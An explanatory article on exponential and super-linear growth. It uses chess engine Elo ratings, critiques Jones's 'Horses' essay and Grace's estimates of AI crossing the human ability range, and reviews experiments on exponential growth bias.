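# Explaining exponential and super-linear growth: chess ratings, AI progress and how people read fast trends

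## Linear, super-linear and exponential growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period. Money grows this way at a fixed rate of compound interest, and so does a colony of bacteria while food and space last. The number of transistors on a microprocessor did too for about four decades. The amounts added are small at first and very large later. People who estimate such growth by intuition tend to guess too low, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. This bias matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers often describe progress there by a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. People also make the opposite mistake and assume that any steep-looking chart shows exponential growth.

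### Adding and multiplying

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Its formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b is the amount added each period and t is the number of periods. Exponential growth multiplies by the same number each period. Its formula is y = a(1 + r)^t, where r is the growth rate, so r = 0.09 means 9% growth per period. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the same contrast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

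Growth is super-linear when the amount added per period increases, so that y(t + 1) − y(t) gets larger as t does. The glossary entry *super-linear growth* on Complexity Explorer, an online course site, defines it more loosely as growth faster than linear. Exponential growth is one kind of super-linear growth, but there are others. Computer scientists use the word for the running time of programs, and Boston University's lecture slide *Time Complexity Classes* lists N log N, N² and N³ as super-linear but not exponential.

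Three series that all start from 1 show the difference.

| Period t | Linear: 1 + t | Squared: (1 + t)² | Growth of the squared series | Doubling: 2^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 300% | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 125% | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 78% | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 56% | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 44% | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 49 | 36% | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 64 | 31% | 128 |
| 8 | 9 | 81 | 27% | 256 |
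| 9 | 10 | 100 | 23% | 512 |
| 10 | 11 | 121 | 21% | 1,024 |

The squared series is super-linear because it adds more each period, first 3, then 5, then 7, and 21 in the last. It is not exponential, because its percentage growth falls from 300% to 21% and would keep falling towards zero, whereas the doubling series grows by 100% every period.

In the early rows, through period five, the squared series is ahead, 36 against 32, and someone who had only those rows might well pick it as the faster of the two. Any growing exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial (a sum of fixed powers of t, such as squares and cubes), as a calculus handout from the University of New Mexico has students show. But this can take a long time. A series that starts at 1 and grows by 1% per period needs almost 1,500 periods to pass the squared one.

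Exponential growth can be slow, although many people use "exponential" to mean "fast". Laboratorium's blog post *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006) gives the example of a quantity that multiplies by 1.0000001 each period. Its growth is exponential, but it takes about 6.9 million periods to double. The post's second complaint is more useful for reading charts: almost any function fits when there are only two data points, a small one before and a large one after. A rise from 1 to 1,024 over ten periods could be ten doublings or a straight line that adds 102.3 each period, and telling them apart requires the points in between.

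### Growth rates and doubling times

An exponential series has one doubling time from beginning to end. To find it, call the doubling time T and ask when the series reaches twice its starting value:

a(1 + r)^T = 2a

The starting value a cancels, which is why going from 100 to 200 takes exactly as long as going from 1 million to 2 million. Taking natural logarithms of what remains, (1 + r)^T = 2, gives

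T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 9% growth a day, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0862, or about 8 days. The growth rate for a known doubling time T is r = 2^(1/T) − 1.

Many texts write exponential growth as y = ae^(kt), where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and the doubling time as ln 2 / k. The two versions agree because k = ln(1 + r). k is the continuous growth rate, and it is a little smaller than the percentage growth per period: 8.6% when r is 9%. A common shortcut, the "rule of 70", estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. For 9% daily growth it gives 7.8 days, close to the exact 8.0. The rule is accurate only for small percentages. For a quantity that grows by 100% per period, it gives 0.7 periods when the right answer is 1.

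For AI trends, the usual conversion is from a doubling time in months to a yearly multiple. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the yearly multiple is 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Multiple after one year | Multiple after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6% | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 10% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 19% | 8 | 64 |
| 3 months | 26% | 16 | 256 |

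A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it grows to eight times its starting value. In the table, shortening the doubling time from four months to three doubles the result after a year, to sixteen times the starting value. An error of one month in an estimated doubling time can therefore matter a great deal if the doubling time is short, but hardly at all if it is long.

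### Super-exponential growth and the S-curve

If the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, the growth is super-exponential. The simplest formula for it is the hyperbola, y = 1/(a − kt), which Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fits to world population. (Here a and k are constants, and k is no longer the growth rate.) The percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity, rather than constant as in exponential growth, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The doubling time is ½(a/k − t), which gets shorter every year. On the curve Nielsen uses for illustration, it is 540 years when measured from the year 1000, 490 years from 1100, and 40 years from 2000.

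In that formula, the denominator reaches zero and the value becomes infinite when t reaches a/k, around the year 2078 on the same curve. Exponential growth, however steep, is finite at every moment. According to Nielsen, the real population began to depart from the hyperbola in about 1950. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that futurists took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it applies to a growth rate that goes to infinity. Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, concedes that the growth rates he expects would strictly speaking be finite.

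Some forms of super-exponential growth are milder. Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. One example is y = 2^(2^t − 1), which starts 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and reaches a 308-digit number at t = 10, but never becomes infinite.

Nielsen argues that doubling times should be used only for exponential growth, since on other curves the doubling time changes along the curve. He is right about projection, because extending one doubling time into the future assumes that growth is exponential, which may be the point in dispute. But he seems too strict about using doubling times to describe growth, since measuring them at different dates is a good way to test whether growth is exponential. If it is, they stay constant.

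Many quantities cannot grow forever, and for these the usual model is the S-curve, which first rises ever faster, passes an inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve. The physicist Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, starts from a simple rule for it: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. As Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, writes it, the formula is

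X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly counts, and the formula reduces to the plain exponential Me^(α(t − t₀)). Up to the midpoint the amount added per period keeps rising, so the first half of an S-curve is super-linear. The amounts shrink after that.

When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 11% at 10% of the ceiling and 33% at 25%, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. Modis tabulates these gaps and suggests 15% as the gap at which most readers would agree that the curves have diverged. The gap reaches 15% at 13% of the ceiling, when about seven-eighths of the growth is still to come. If measurements scatter by 10 or 20%, an early S-curve looks the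 same as an exponential, so a good fit to an exponential so far is not evidence against a ceiling.

### Ordinary and logarithmic axes

On an ordinary chart axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the marks might read 0, 5, 10, 15. A doubling series curves upward on such an axis because each step adds more than the last. *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland's MathBench, gives the example of bacteria that start from a single cell, where the first step adds one cell, the next two and the next four. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the marks might read 1, 10, 100, 1,000.

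Take the doubling series from the first table and draw it on a chart ten centimetres tall, with 1,024 at the top. On an ordinary axis that starts at zero, the whole stretch from period 0 to period 5 lies in the bottom three millimetres. Period 9 is at five centimetres, and the last period alone takes up the upper half of the chart. On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 1,024, every period lifts the line by exactly one centimetre. The reason is that the logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

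log y = log a + t log(1 + r)

This is the formula of a straight line, whose slope depends only on the growth rate. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

A logarithmic axis is therefore a decent test of the type of growth. The squared series rises steeply at first and then flattens, because its percentage growth is falling. An S-curve follows a straight line for a while before it flattens, and hyperbolic growth curves upwards. Absolute amounts are harder to see on this axis. The step from 1 to 2 looks as large as the step from 512 to 1,024, and a reader who forgets this may think progress is steady and modest.

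### The moving "knee"

A linear axis can also mislead readers. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", which he defined as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. His chart of a linear and an exponential trend has a label at the bend.

A blogger, amitp (2005), soon objected in *singularity is near* that exponential curves have no knees. The bend always seems to lie near the right edge of the chart, so a viewer always thinks that it has just happened. He quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that if the chart is redrawn five years later, the knee will have moved forward by five years. Modis makes the same point about the vertical scale, and notes that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

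In the doubling series, the position of the knee depends on where the vertical axis ends. Suppose the eye puts the knee where the curve reaches one-eighth of the chart's height. If the axis ends at 64, the knee is at period 3, where the value is 8. If it ends at 1,024, the value at period 10, the knee is at period 7. If the chart extends to period 20, the knee moves to period 17, and the growth that looked explosive on the chart to period 10 lies in the bottom thousandth. Each doubling of the axis moves the knee later by one doubling time, because squeezing an exponential curve vertically has the same effect as sliding it sideways. gui.do's *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* cuts one series with a constant growth factor into twenty-year windows. Growth seems to take off after 1915 in the first window and after 1935 in the next, where the earlier years look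 flat.

amitp's post wrongly called exponential curves "scale-free", though the error does not affect the post's argument. A commenter, Keith Duggar, objected that they do have a scale, namely a time constant such as the doubling time. If they had none, rescaling would change nothing and the knee would stay where it was.

Another commenter on amitp's post offered a better defence of the knee, suggesting that it might mean the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, as the internet did at some time in the 1990s. Such a moment can be real, but it depends on a threshold in the world, and the shape of the curve does not reveal where that threshold is. In Kurzweil's own parable, about lily pads spreading across a lake, the last few doublings are special because of the size of the lake. The pads double every few days, and the lake's owner leaves for a holiday while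 they cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they have covered the lake and his fish are dead.

### Two separate mistakes

The owner of the lake could have misjudged the growth, expecting the pads to spread over another 1% or so while he was away. Or he could have projected their number correctly and still been wrong about what it meant for the fish. The evidence on how people read fast trends therefore has to cover both whether they misjudge the growth itself and whether they misjudge what the measured quantity stands for.

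The choice of unit can change the type of growth. If a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the same progress can correctly be called exponential in one unit and linear in the other. AI researchers may report a time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete, while chess players use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Whether progress is "exponential" therefore depends on the unit as well as on the machines. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, scorned computer chess five years before a computer defeated him in 1997. Kurzweil attributed the defeat to the yearly doubling of computer power. Five doublings make a machine 32 times as powerful, but the doubling time is not enough to work out how many more games it will win.

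## The historical record of chess programs

Working out how many more games a faster machine will win requires a scale of playing strength, such as the Elo rating used in chess. A Swedish association used Elo ratings to rank chess programs from 1984 to 2023, and champions played the best machines in public matches during much of that period. The programs' ratings rose at a fairly even pace for decades, but their results against any one strong player changed mostly within a few years.

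### How Elo ratings predict results

A difference between two Elo ratings translates into an expected score, the average number of points per game that a player should collect. A win counts 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The formula, which Orr (2012), in *Basic Rating Formulae*, explains for Irish players, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, D is 0, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is one half. With a lead of 200 points the power of ten is 0.316, so the player should score 1/1.316, or 76%, and the opponent the other 24%. This is not the same as a 76% chance of winning. A player could reach 76% with 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

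After each event, a player's rating rises if she scored more than expected and falls if she scored less. In Orr's example, a player rated 2000 beats an equal opponent and draws with someone rated 2200. Her expected score is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, and she scores 1.5. Her rating rises by the difference, 0.76, times a fixed factor, here 40, which comes to about 30 points.

Dividing the player's expected score by the opponent's gives the odds, or points won for each point lost, which simplify to 10^(D/400). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every further 120 points roughly doubles them.

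FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale arbitrary and uses a printed table instead of the formula. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables. The differences are small but grow with the rating gap. An expected score of 90% takes a lead of 366 points in the current table and 382 by the formula. Above 735 points, FIDE rounds the expected score up to 100%, but ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that a player 500 or 600 points ahead would probably still give up a draw in ten or twenty games.

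### A program that gains 50 points a year

Suppose a player starts 1,000 points ahead of a program. The program gains 50 points a year and the player stays at the same strength.

| Year | Player's lead | Program's points for every 100 of the player's | Player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 750 | 1.3 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 5.6 | 94.7% |
| 15 | 250 | 24 | 80.8% |
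| 20 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 25 | −250 | 422 | 19.2% |

The same program's improvement can be described by three different curves. Its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds against the player grow exponentially, by 33% a year, doubling about every 2.4 years. The player's results fall along an S-curve.

The player, however, sees only the results. In the first five years the player's expected score falls by one percentage point, which nobody could notice without playing hundreds of games. Between years 15 and 20 it falls by 31 points. The score falls by about 0.1 percentage points a year at the start and about 7 a year when the player and program are equally strong, although the program's rating rises by the same amount in both years.

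After ten years, the player's score has dropped from 99.7% to 94.7%, or half a percentage point a year. Extending that trend in a straight line puts equality another 89 years away, when it is really ten years away. An observer who watched only the years around equality, around year 20, might make the opposite error and think that the program had suddenly begun to improve much faster. Around year 30, when the player's score has fallen to 5% and can hardly fall further, the same observer might decide that the program had stalled.

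### The Swedish list

Real programs did gain about 50 points a year, at least for three decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, played programs against one another in thousands of games at tournament speed. These are the ratings of its year-end leaders:

| Period | Leader's rating at the start | Leader's rating at the end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1995 | 1827 | 2306 | 48 |
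| 1995–2005 | 2306 | 2808 | 50 |
| 2005–2015 | 2808 | 3334 | 53 |
| 2015–2023 | 3334 | 3586 | 32 |

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, searched this list for sudden jumps. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) assumes a linear trend in rating and measures each jump by the years of ordinary progress it equals. The group found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth ten years or more. The largest it reports, in 2008, was worth four years.

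The pace of improvement is strikingly even over ten-year stretches but much less even from one year to the next. The leader's rating rose by 303 points in 2008 and then by 3 points in total over the following five years. A reader would have concluded that computer chess had reached its limit if they had seen only the ratings from 2008 to 2013, or that it was improving explosively if they had seen only those from 2007 and 2008.

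The jump in 2008 had two causes. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with four processor cores, and at the same time a much stronger program, Rybka 3, entered the list. AI Impacts quotes an earlier report by its founder, Katja Grace, who separated the two. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which is a fair estimate of the new computer's contribution. By this estimate, better software accounts for most of the 303 points. Rybka also rose sharply on other lists whose testers had not changed their hardware.

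The data are somewhat second-hand. AI Impacts worked from an online copy of the ratings that it had not verified. Our World in Data's *computer chess ability* (2025) has a similar series, but its compilers read the leading programs for 1985–2019 off a video by hand. An error of a few points would make no difference to averages over a decade, though it could matter for a single year.

### How much computing power was worth

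In chess, exponential growth in computing power can produce linear growth in ratings. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, five years would add 150 to 300 points. The machine would then be 32 times as powerful and would score between 70% and 85% against an opponent it used to match.

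Grace's range is probably too low for early programs. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, recalled gains of about 100 points per doubling in the early 1980s. Later doublings also add fewer points within a single program. In one test of Houdini, doubling the positions examined per move from 2,000 to 4,000 added about 300 points, while doubling them from 2 million to 4 million added only about 80.

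If each doubling of computing power adds fewer rating points than the one before, steady growth in computing power alone should make ratings rise more and more slowly. The Swedish ratings rose in a straight line for thirty years, so either computing power grew faster than usual or, more likely, better software made up the difference. The straight line has several causes, and the Elo formula does not guarantee that it will continue.

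### Current ratings and what they are worth

The strongest programs have kept improving since the Swedish association stopped publishing its list in 2023. Pohl (2026), who runs a testing site, rates the free program Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, at 3905. Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, is at 3811 on Pohl's list, so the gain was about 30 points a year.

The level of the ratings, however, depends on the tester's choices. Pohl sets the 3905 himself and calculates the other ratings from it. Other testers choose different starting points and time limits, and sometimes different forms of chess. The previous version, Stockfish 18, therefore has many ratings, including those from Computer Chess Index (2026) for several time limits and those from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, for chess with a shuffled starting position.

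| Source | Games | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | Short time limit | 3553 |
| Computer Chess Index | Longest time limit | 3665 |
| Banks | Chess324, a shuffled variant | 3829 |
| Pohl | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3875 |
| Banks | Fischer random chess, another shuffled variant | 4093 |

The program's lowest and highest ratings differ by 540 points. If two different players were that far apart, the stronger would score 96% against the weaker. Because these ratings all belong to one program, the gap reflects who else was in the pool, what they were playing and where the tester set the zero point of the rating scale.

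For the same reason, the formula can't reliably predict a champion's results against a program from the difference between their ratings if the two come from separate pools. Elo differences predict results between players whose games connect them, directly or through common opponents. The Swedish association adjusted its scale in 2000 using games against humans, so comparisons near that year are fairly sound. Pohl holds that no "realistic" human figure exists for today's programs, and labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo. A program rated 3905 would undoubtedly beat any human, but we can't use its rating to estimate how often a human would draw.

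Hardware causes a similar problem, because an entry on a rating list describes a program together with the computer it ran on. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found no old program running on a modern machine in the CCRL list. Fritz 5.32, from 1997, was listed with a 90 MHz Pentium, while current programs ran on processors many generations newer. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) records that Leela Chess Zero, the last program to lead the Swedish list, needed a graphics card. A rise in these ratings therefore reflects progress in the best chess available on the tester's equipment, which is reasonable to track but is not the same as progress in programming.

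Finally, draws make the top of the scale hard to interpret. In a set of 39,000 of Pohl's games, 63% were draws and Black won 41 games, even though he uses openings from a collection designed to prevent draws. A better program can't beat an opponent that no longer loses, so further improvement changes fewer and fewer results. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 42 points a year between September 2020 and January 2026 at the short time limit, but only 25 at the longest, where both sides have time to avoid mistakes. It is unclear whether the programs are nearing the limits of chess or the results have just stopped reflecting improvement.

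### Jones's "Horses"

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, based the essay *Horses* (December 2025) on the contrast between steady progress and sudden defeat. Its opening, quoted in Conffab's post *Horses* (2025), explains the title with the example of steam engines, which appeared in 1700 and improved by 20% a decade for two centuries. Horses "didn't notice at all" for the first 120 years, but 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones concludes that engines improved steadily but "equivalence to horses was sudden".

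His next case is chess, where he writes that programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a human grandmaster (the highest title in chess) could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. His last case is his own job at Anthropic, which included answering colleagues' technical questions until the company's AI model, Claude, took over much of the work.

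The general idea is sound, since it is just the S-curve from the worked example. The chess numbers do not fit together, though. By the formula, an expected score of 90% takes a lead of 382 points and 10% takes a deficit of 382, so the program has to gain about 763 points. At 50 points a year this takes 15 years. Ten years would require 76 points a year. In ten years at the pace Jones gives, the grandmaster would go from 81% to 19%, which is still a dramatic reversal and would have served the essay just as well. (Reading "win 90%" as an expected score is generous to him, because it counts draws as half-wins.)

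### Was the grandmaster winning in 2000?

The date is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. By 2000 the best machines were about as strong as the best humans, as the main matches show.

| Year | Human | Machine | Human's points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Thought | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½ of 6 | 42% |
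| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½ of 6 | 8% |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 of 6 | 33% |

Two world champions scored 9½ points out of 20 against computers in the three matches from 1997 to 2003, the last of which was a 3–3 tie (ChessBase, 2003). Players with an expected score of 90% would have scored about 18. In July 2000 the organisers of the Dortmund chess meeting admitted the program Junior to the event (Chessprogramming wiki). They would be very unlikely to have admitted a program that was going to lose nine games in ten.

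Short matches are poor evidence about exact strength. A 4–4 result with four draws is compatible with a true gap of up to about 190 points in either direction, or almost four years of progress at 50 points a year. So the table isn't enough to show whether machines drew level in 1997 or in 2003. Some people also thought the conditions of the 1997 match favoured Deep Blue. But on any reading of these results, a grandmaster would have been well below 90% in 2000.

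Jones might have had ordinary computers in mind, and Deep Blue was not one. *Measuring hardware overhang* lists 30 processors and 480 special chess chips for Deep Blue, when a common home computer had a single 300 MHz processor. In the same year, the best program on the Swedish list ran on a home computer and had a rating of 2418. Kasparov, whose rating peaked at 2851, would have been expected to score about 92% against it. When computers caught up with people therefore depends heavily on which computer is meant.

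Jones's claim fits the Swedish list a little better. The leader in 2000 was rated 2607, and a player would have needed a rating of 2989, which no human has ever had, to expect to score 90% against it. Kasparov at his peak could expect 80%, and a grandmaster rated 2500 only 35%. For Kasparov, the fall from 90% to 10% would have taken ten years, from about 1998 to 2008, but only because of the jump in 2008. For the grandmaster, it would have run from about 1990 to 2006. Fifteen years is the better rule, because the ten-year figure fits only the best player in the world during one unusually fast decade.

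Improvements in chess programs could seem abrupt to individual players. David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by 3½–1½. He then beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in April 1984, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989. These were short matches against very different machines, but Levy went from winning every game to losing every game in less than six years, with no sign in his 1984 results that this would happen.

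The Harvard Cup, an American series of team matches, gives a smoother record because it had more games. The human team scored 84% in 1989, 75% in 1991 and 65% in 1995. The players changed from year to year, but the scores roughly follow the upper half of a falling S-curve.

### Passing one player and passing everyone

Grace had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from chess ten years before Jones. She asked how long an AI system with ordinary human ability would take to reach Einstein's. She observed that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and that backgammon programs took about two decades. She argued that if narrow skills take this long, we should not expect a general system that combines many of them to move quickly through the human range either.

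AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), also by Grace, estimates that the crossing took about 49 years. It counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, passing both Kasparov's 2851 and the highest human rating ever, 2882. AI Impacts admits that the starting point is weak. It comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 points in about 1950. The end point compares ratings from two separate pools. Ending at Deep Blue's victory in 1997 instead gives 40 years, so an estimate of four to five decades seems safe.

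Jones and Grace do not really disagree about the facts. They are measuring different distances at the same speed.

| Distance | Elo points | Time at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| One player's expected score falls from 75% to 25% | 382 | 8 years |
| One player's expected score falls from 90% to 10% | 763 | 15 years |
| One player's expected score falls from 99% to 1% | 1,597 | 32 years |
| Program rises from a beginner (800) to the human record (2882) | 2,082 | 42 years |

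How suddenly chess programs overtook humans depends on the start and end points one chooses. Programs took 32 years to go from scoring 1% of the points against a given player to scoring 99%, which is not sudden. The middle of that period feels sudden, but even that took years. There was no single moment when programs overtook the whole population of players, because in any given year they were about equal to some people, far stronger than others and far weaker than the rest.

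Faster progress would shorten all the times in the table proportionally. At 500 points a year, a program would pass a single player in a year and a half and the whole human range in about four years. The chess record therefore supports the claim that steady progress produces an abrupt change in results, but it can't be used to predict how many years that change would take in another field, where the rate of progress and the width of the human range may both be different.

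Grace offered reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more training data. Human thinking may also gain more from extra computing power than chess programs do. She estimated this gain roughly from a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain sizes typically vary by about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations, which would go with about two standard deviations of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At 300 points per doubling, the human range is 7 doublings wide, compared with 35 to 70 at the 30 to 60 points per doubling she gives for chess programs.

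A lot depends on that small calculation. It extrapolates from differences among people whose brain sizes vary by about a tenth to a brain twice as large, which nobody has observed. Grace calls the correlations problematic but suggestive, and their problems seem to matter more than what they suggest.

A reader raised a better objection in a comment under her post. The gap between a beginner and Kasparov is mostly due to training, and people may choose competitive games because practice helps so much in them. If so, the 2,082 points measure how much a person can improve through study, and the range of ability among people with equal training may be much narrower. An AI system that improved in general ability could then cross that narrower range much faster than chess programs crossed the 2,082 points. Chess ratings can't show whether this is true, because they don't separate talent from study.

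### Winning games and taking over work

A chess game has a clear winner, and the stronger side wins even if the margin is slight. In most work, a system that is slightly better than a person doesn't automatically replace that person. It also has to be cheaper, fit into the way the work is organized and find a buyer.

Jones's horses are an example. The first 120 years after 1700 end in 1820, but by his own account the horses did not disappear until after 1930. His figures for the engines cannot explain the timing either. If engines had kept improving by 20% a decade, they would have improved by only 44% during the two decades in which nine out of ten horses disappeared. Steam locomotives could outpull horses a hundred years earlier, but they could not plough a field or deliver milk. In the twentieth century, small motors became cheap enough to do the rest of the horse's work. The horses disappeared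 quickly, but their disappearance followed the price and spread of motors and tractors at least as much as the point at which engines became more capable than horses.

The evidence from Anthropic has a related weakness. Jones's chart, as Conffab describes it, counts the technical questions that people and the AI answered each month from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The AI's count rises sharply from October 2024 and passes the human count by early 2025, while the human count declines. But these counts don't measure how good the answers were, and employees may ask the AI many questions they would never have asked a colleague. The steep rise in the AI's count could therefore come from convenience or from a sudden arrival at human level. The decline in the human count is better evidence of replacement, and it is more gradual than the AI's rise.

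People still play chess professionally, even though programs can beat them. The public wants to watch people play, and FIDE still rates their games every month. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating on record, 2882, in May 2014, eight years after Rybka passed the best humans on the Swedish list. AI Impacts thinks the record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players can learn from them.

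## Experiments on how people extrapolate growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can continue an exponential series by intuition. In the usual task, participants see a few numbers or a curve and then predict a later value. Most guess far too low, and the error grows as the growth rate rises. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. It is also unclear how well the results apply to real trends, which can stop.

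### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, ran what seems to be the first published experiment on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, with values such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

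They described the answers with a simple model, which Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restated in 1977. Suppose the true series multiplies by e^b every year. People answer as if it multiplied by

αe^(βb)

Here β is the share of the true growth that a person takes into account, and α is the person's tendency to give large estimates, whatever the growth rate. A person with α = 1 and β = 1 would always be right. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. Participants differed mainly in α.

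A β of 0.20 means that five years of growth count for as much as one year should. If α is 1, the prediction for the pollution index is 403, which is the correct value for just one year ahead. Raising α to 1.1 gives about 650. The typical participant therefore did about as badly as someone who extended the trend in a straight line, adding the last year's increase of 93 each year to reach 613.

### A flaw in the founding study

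The 1975 experiment became the standard reference for the bias, and other researchers had cited it at least 320 times by January 2022. Hamann (2022) reviewed it in *On getting it right by being wrong* and judged it "seriously flawed". Hamann says the case is a reminder that even experienced researchers easily underestimate exponential dynamics, and criticizes later researchers for repeating the result for decades without checking it.

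Small mistakes lead to large errors in this kind of task. Moving the target date one year earlier changes the correct answer from 22,026 to 8,103. Rounding also has an effect, because the first number in the series is 2.72 but was printed as 3. A participant who worked out the growth rate from the printed 3 and 148 would get about 19,400.

Only a very large error in the target would reverse the result, though. Even if the correct answer were half of 22,026, nine in ten participants would still have answered below it. The answers implied by the model, in the hundreds, are also far below 8,103. The direction of the error is more reliable than the exact figures, including the β of 0.20 that later papers by Wagenaar and his colleagues used as their point of comparison. Other researchers have since found underestimation with savings accounts, epidemics and scatterplots, so the evidence for the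 direction doesn't depend on the 1975 data.

### Series that fall instead of rise

Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people would extrapolate growth better if they saw it as a decline. A rising population, for example, means less land per person, and rising prices mean that a dollar buys less petrol. The researchers gave 21 falling series, covering 1971 to 1975, to 35 students at Utrecht. The students had 30 seconds for each series and were told to use their intuition instead of formal mathematics.

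One group predicted the value for 1980. The median β in this group was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were close to the correct answers. For example, if a series started at 25,000 and roughly halved every year, the students would have seen it fall to 1,520. The correct value five years later is 46, and the median parameters give 103, about twice the correct value. For a series that roughly doubles every year, the 1975 parameters give a prediction that is one-sixteenth of the correct value.

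This is a big improvement, but it comes from comparing two experiments with different participants, one of which Hamann criticised. The falling series also made the task easier for reasons that have little to do with understanding growth. The students had already seen most of the fall, and the answer had to lie between the last number and zero, as Timmers and Wagenaar point out, whereas a rising series has no such limit.

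The other group had to say when each series would reach a given level, and did better still. The correct date was 1980 in all 21 problems, and even the weaker students (those at the third quartile) gave dates between 1980 and 1982. But a student who always guessed "in about five years" would have got a perfect score without noticing any difference between the series.

### Two formulas for the bias

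Economists have written the bias as a formula with one parameter, mainly to study saving and borrowing. In the two best-known versions, the quantity starts at 1 and grows at rate r per period, so its true value after t periods is (1 + r)^t.

Stango and Zinman (2009) assume that people shrink the exponent. The perceived value is

(1 + r)^((1 − θ)t)

where θ runs from 0 for a person with no bias to 1 for a person who sees no growth at all. Someone with a θ of 0.5 perceives half as many doublings as there really are, so a quantity that doubles every four months seems to double every eight. If α is 1, this is the Wagenaar model with another name for the parameter, since β is the same as 1 − θ.

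Levy and Tasoff (2016) assume instead that people compound part of the growth and just add up the rest. With λ for the part they compound, the perceived value is

(1 + λr)^t + (1 − λ)rt

Levy and Tasoff call this parameter α, but it is written as λ here to avoid confusion with Wagenaar's α. The formula gives the true value when λ is 1 and linear growth, 1 + rt, when λ is 0.

At 100% growth for 20 periods, the formulas give these values:

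| Person | Calculation | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2^20 | 1,048,576 |
| Levy–Tasoff, λ = 0.5 | 1.5^20 + 10 | 3,335 |
| Stango–Zinman, θ = 0.5 | 2^10 | 1,024 |
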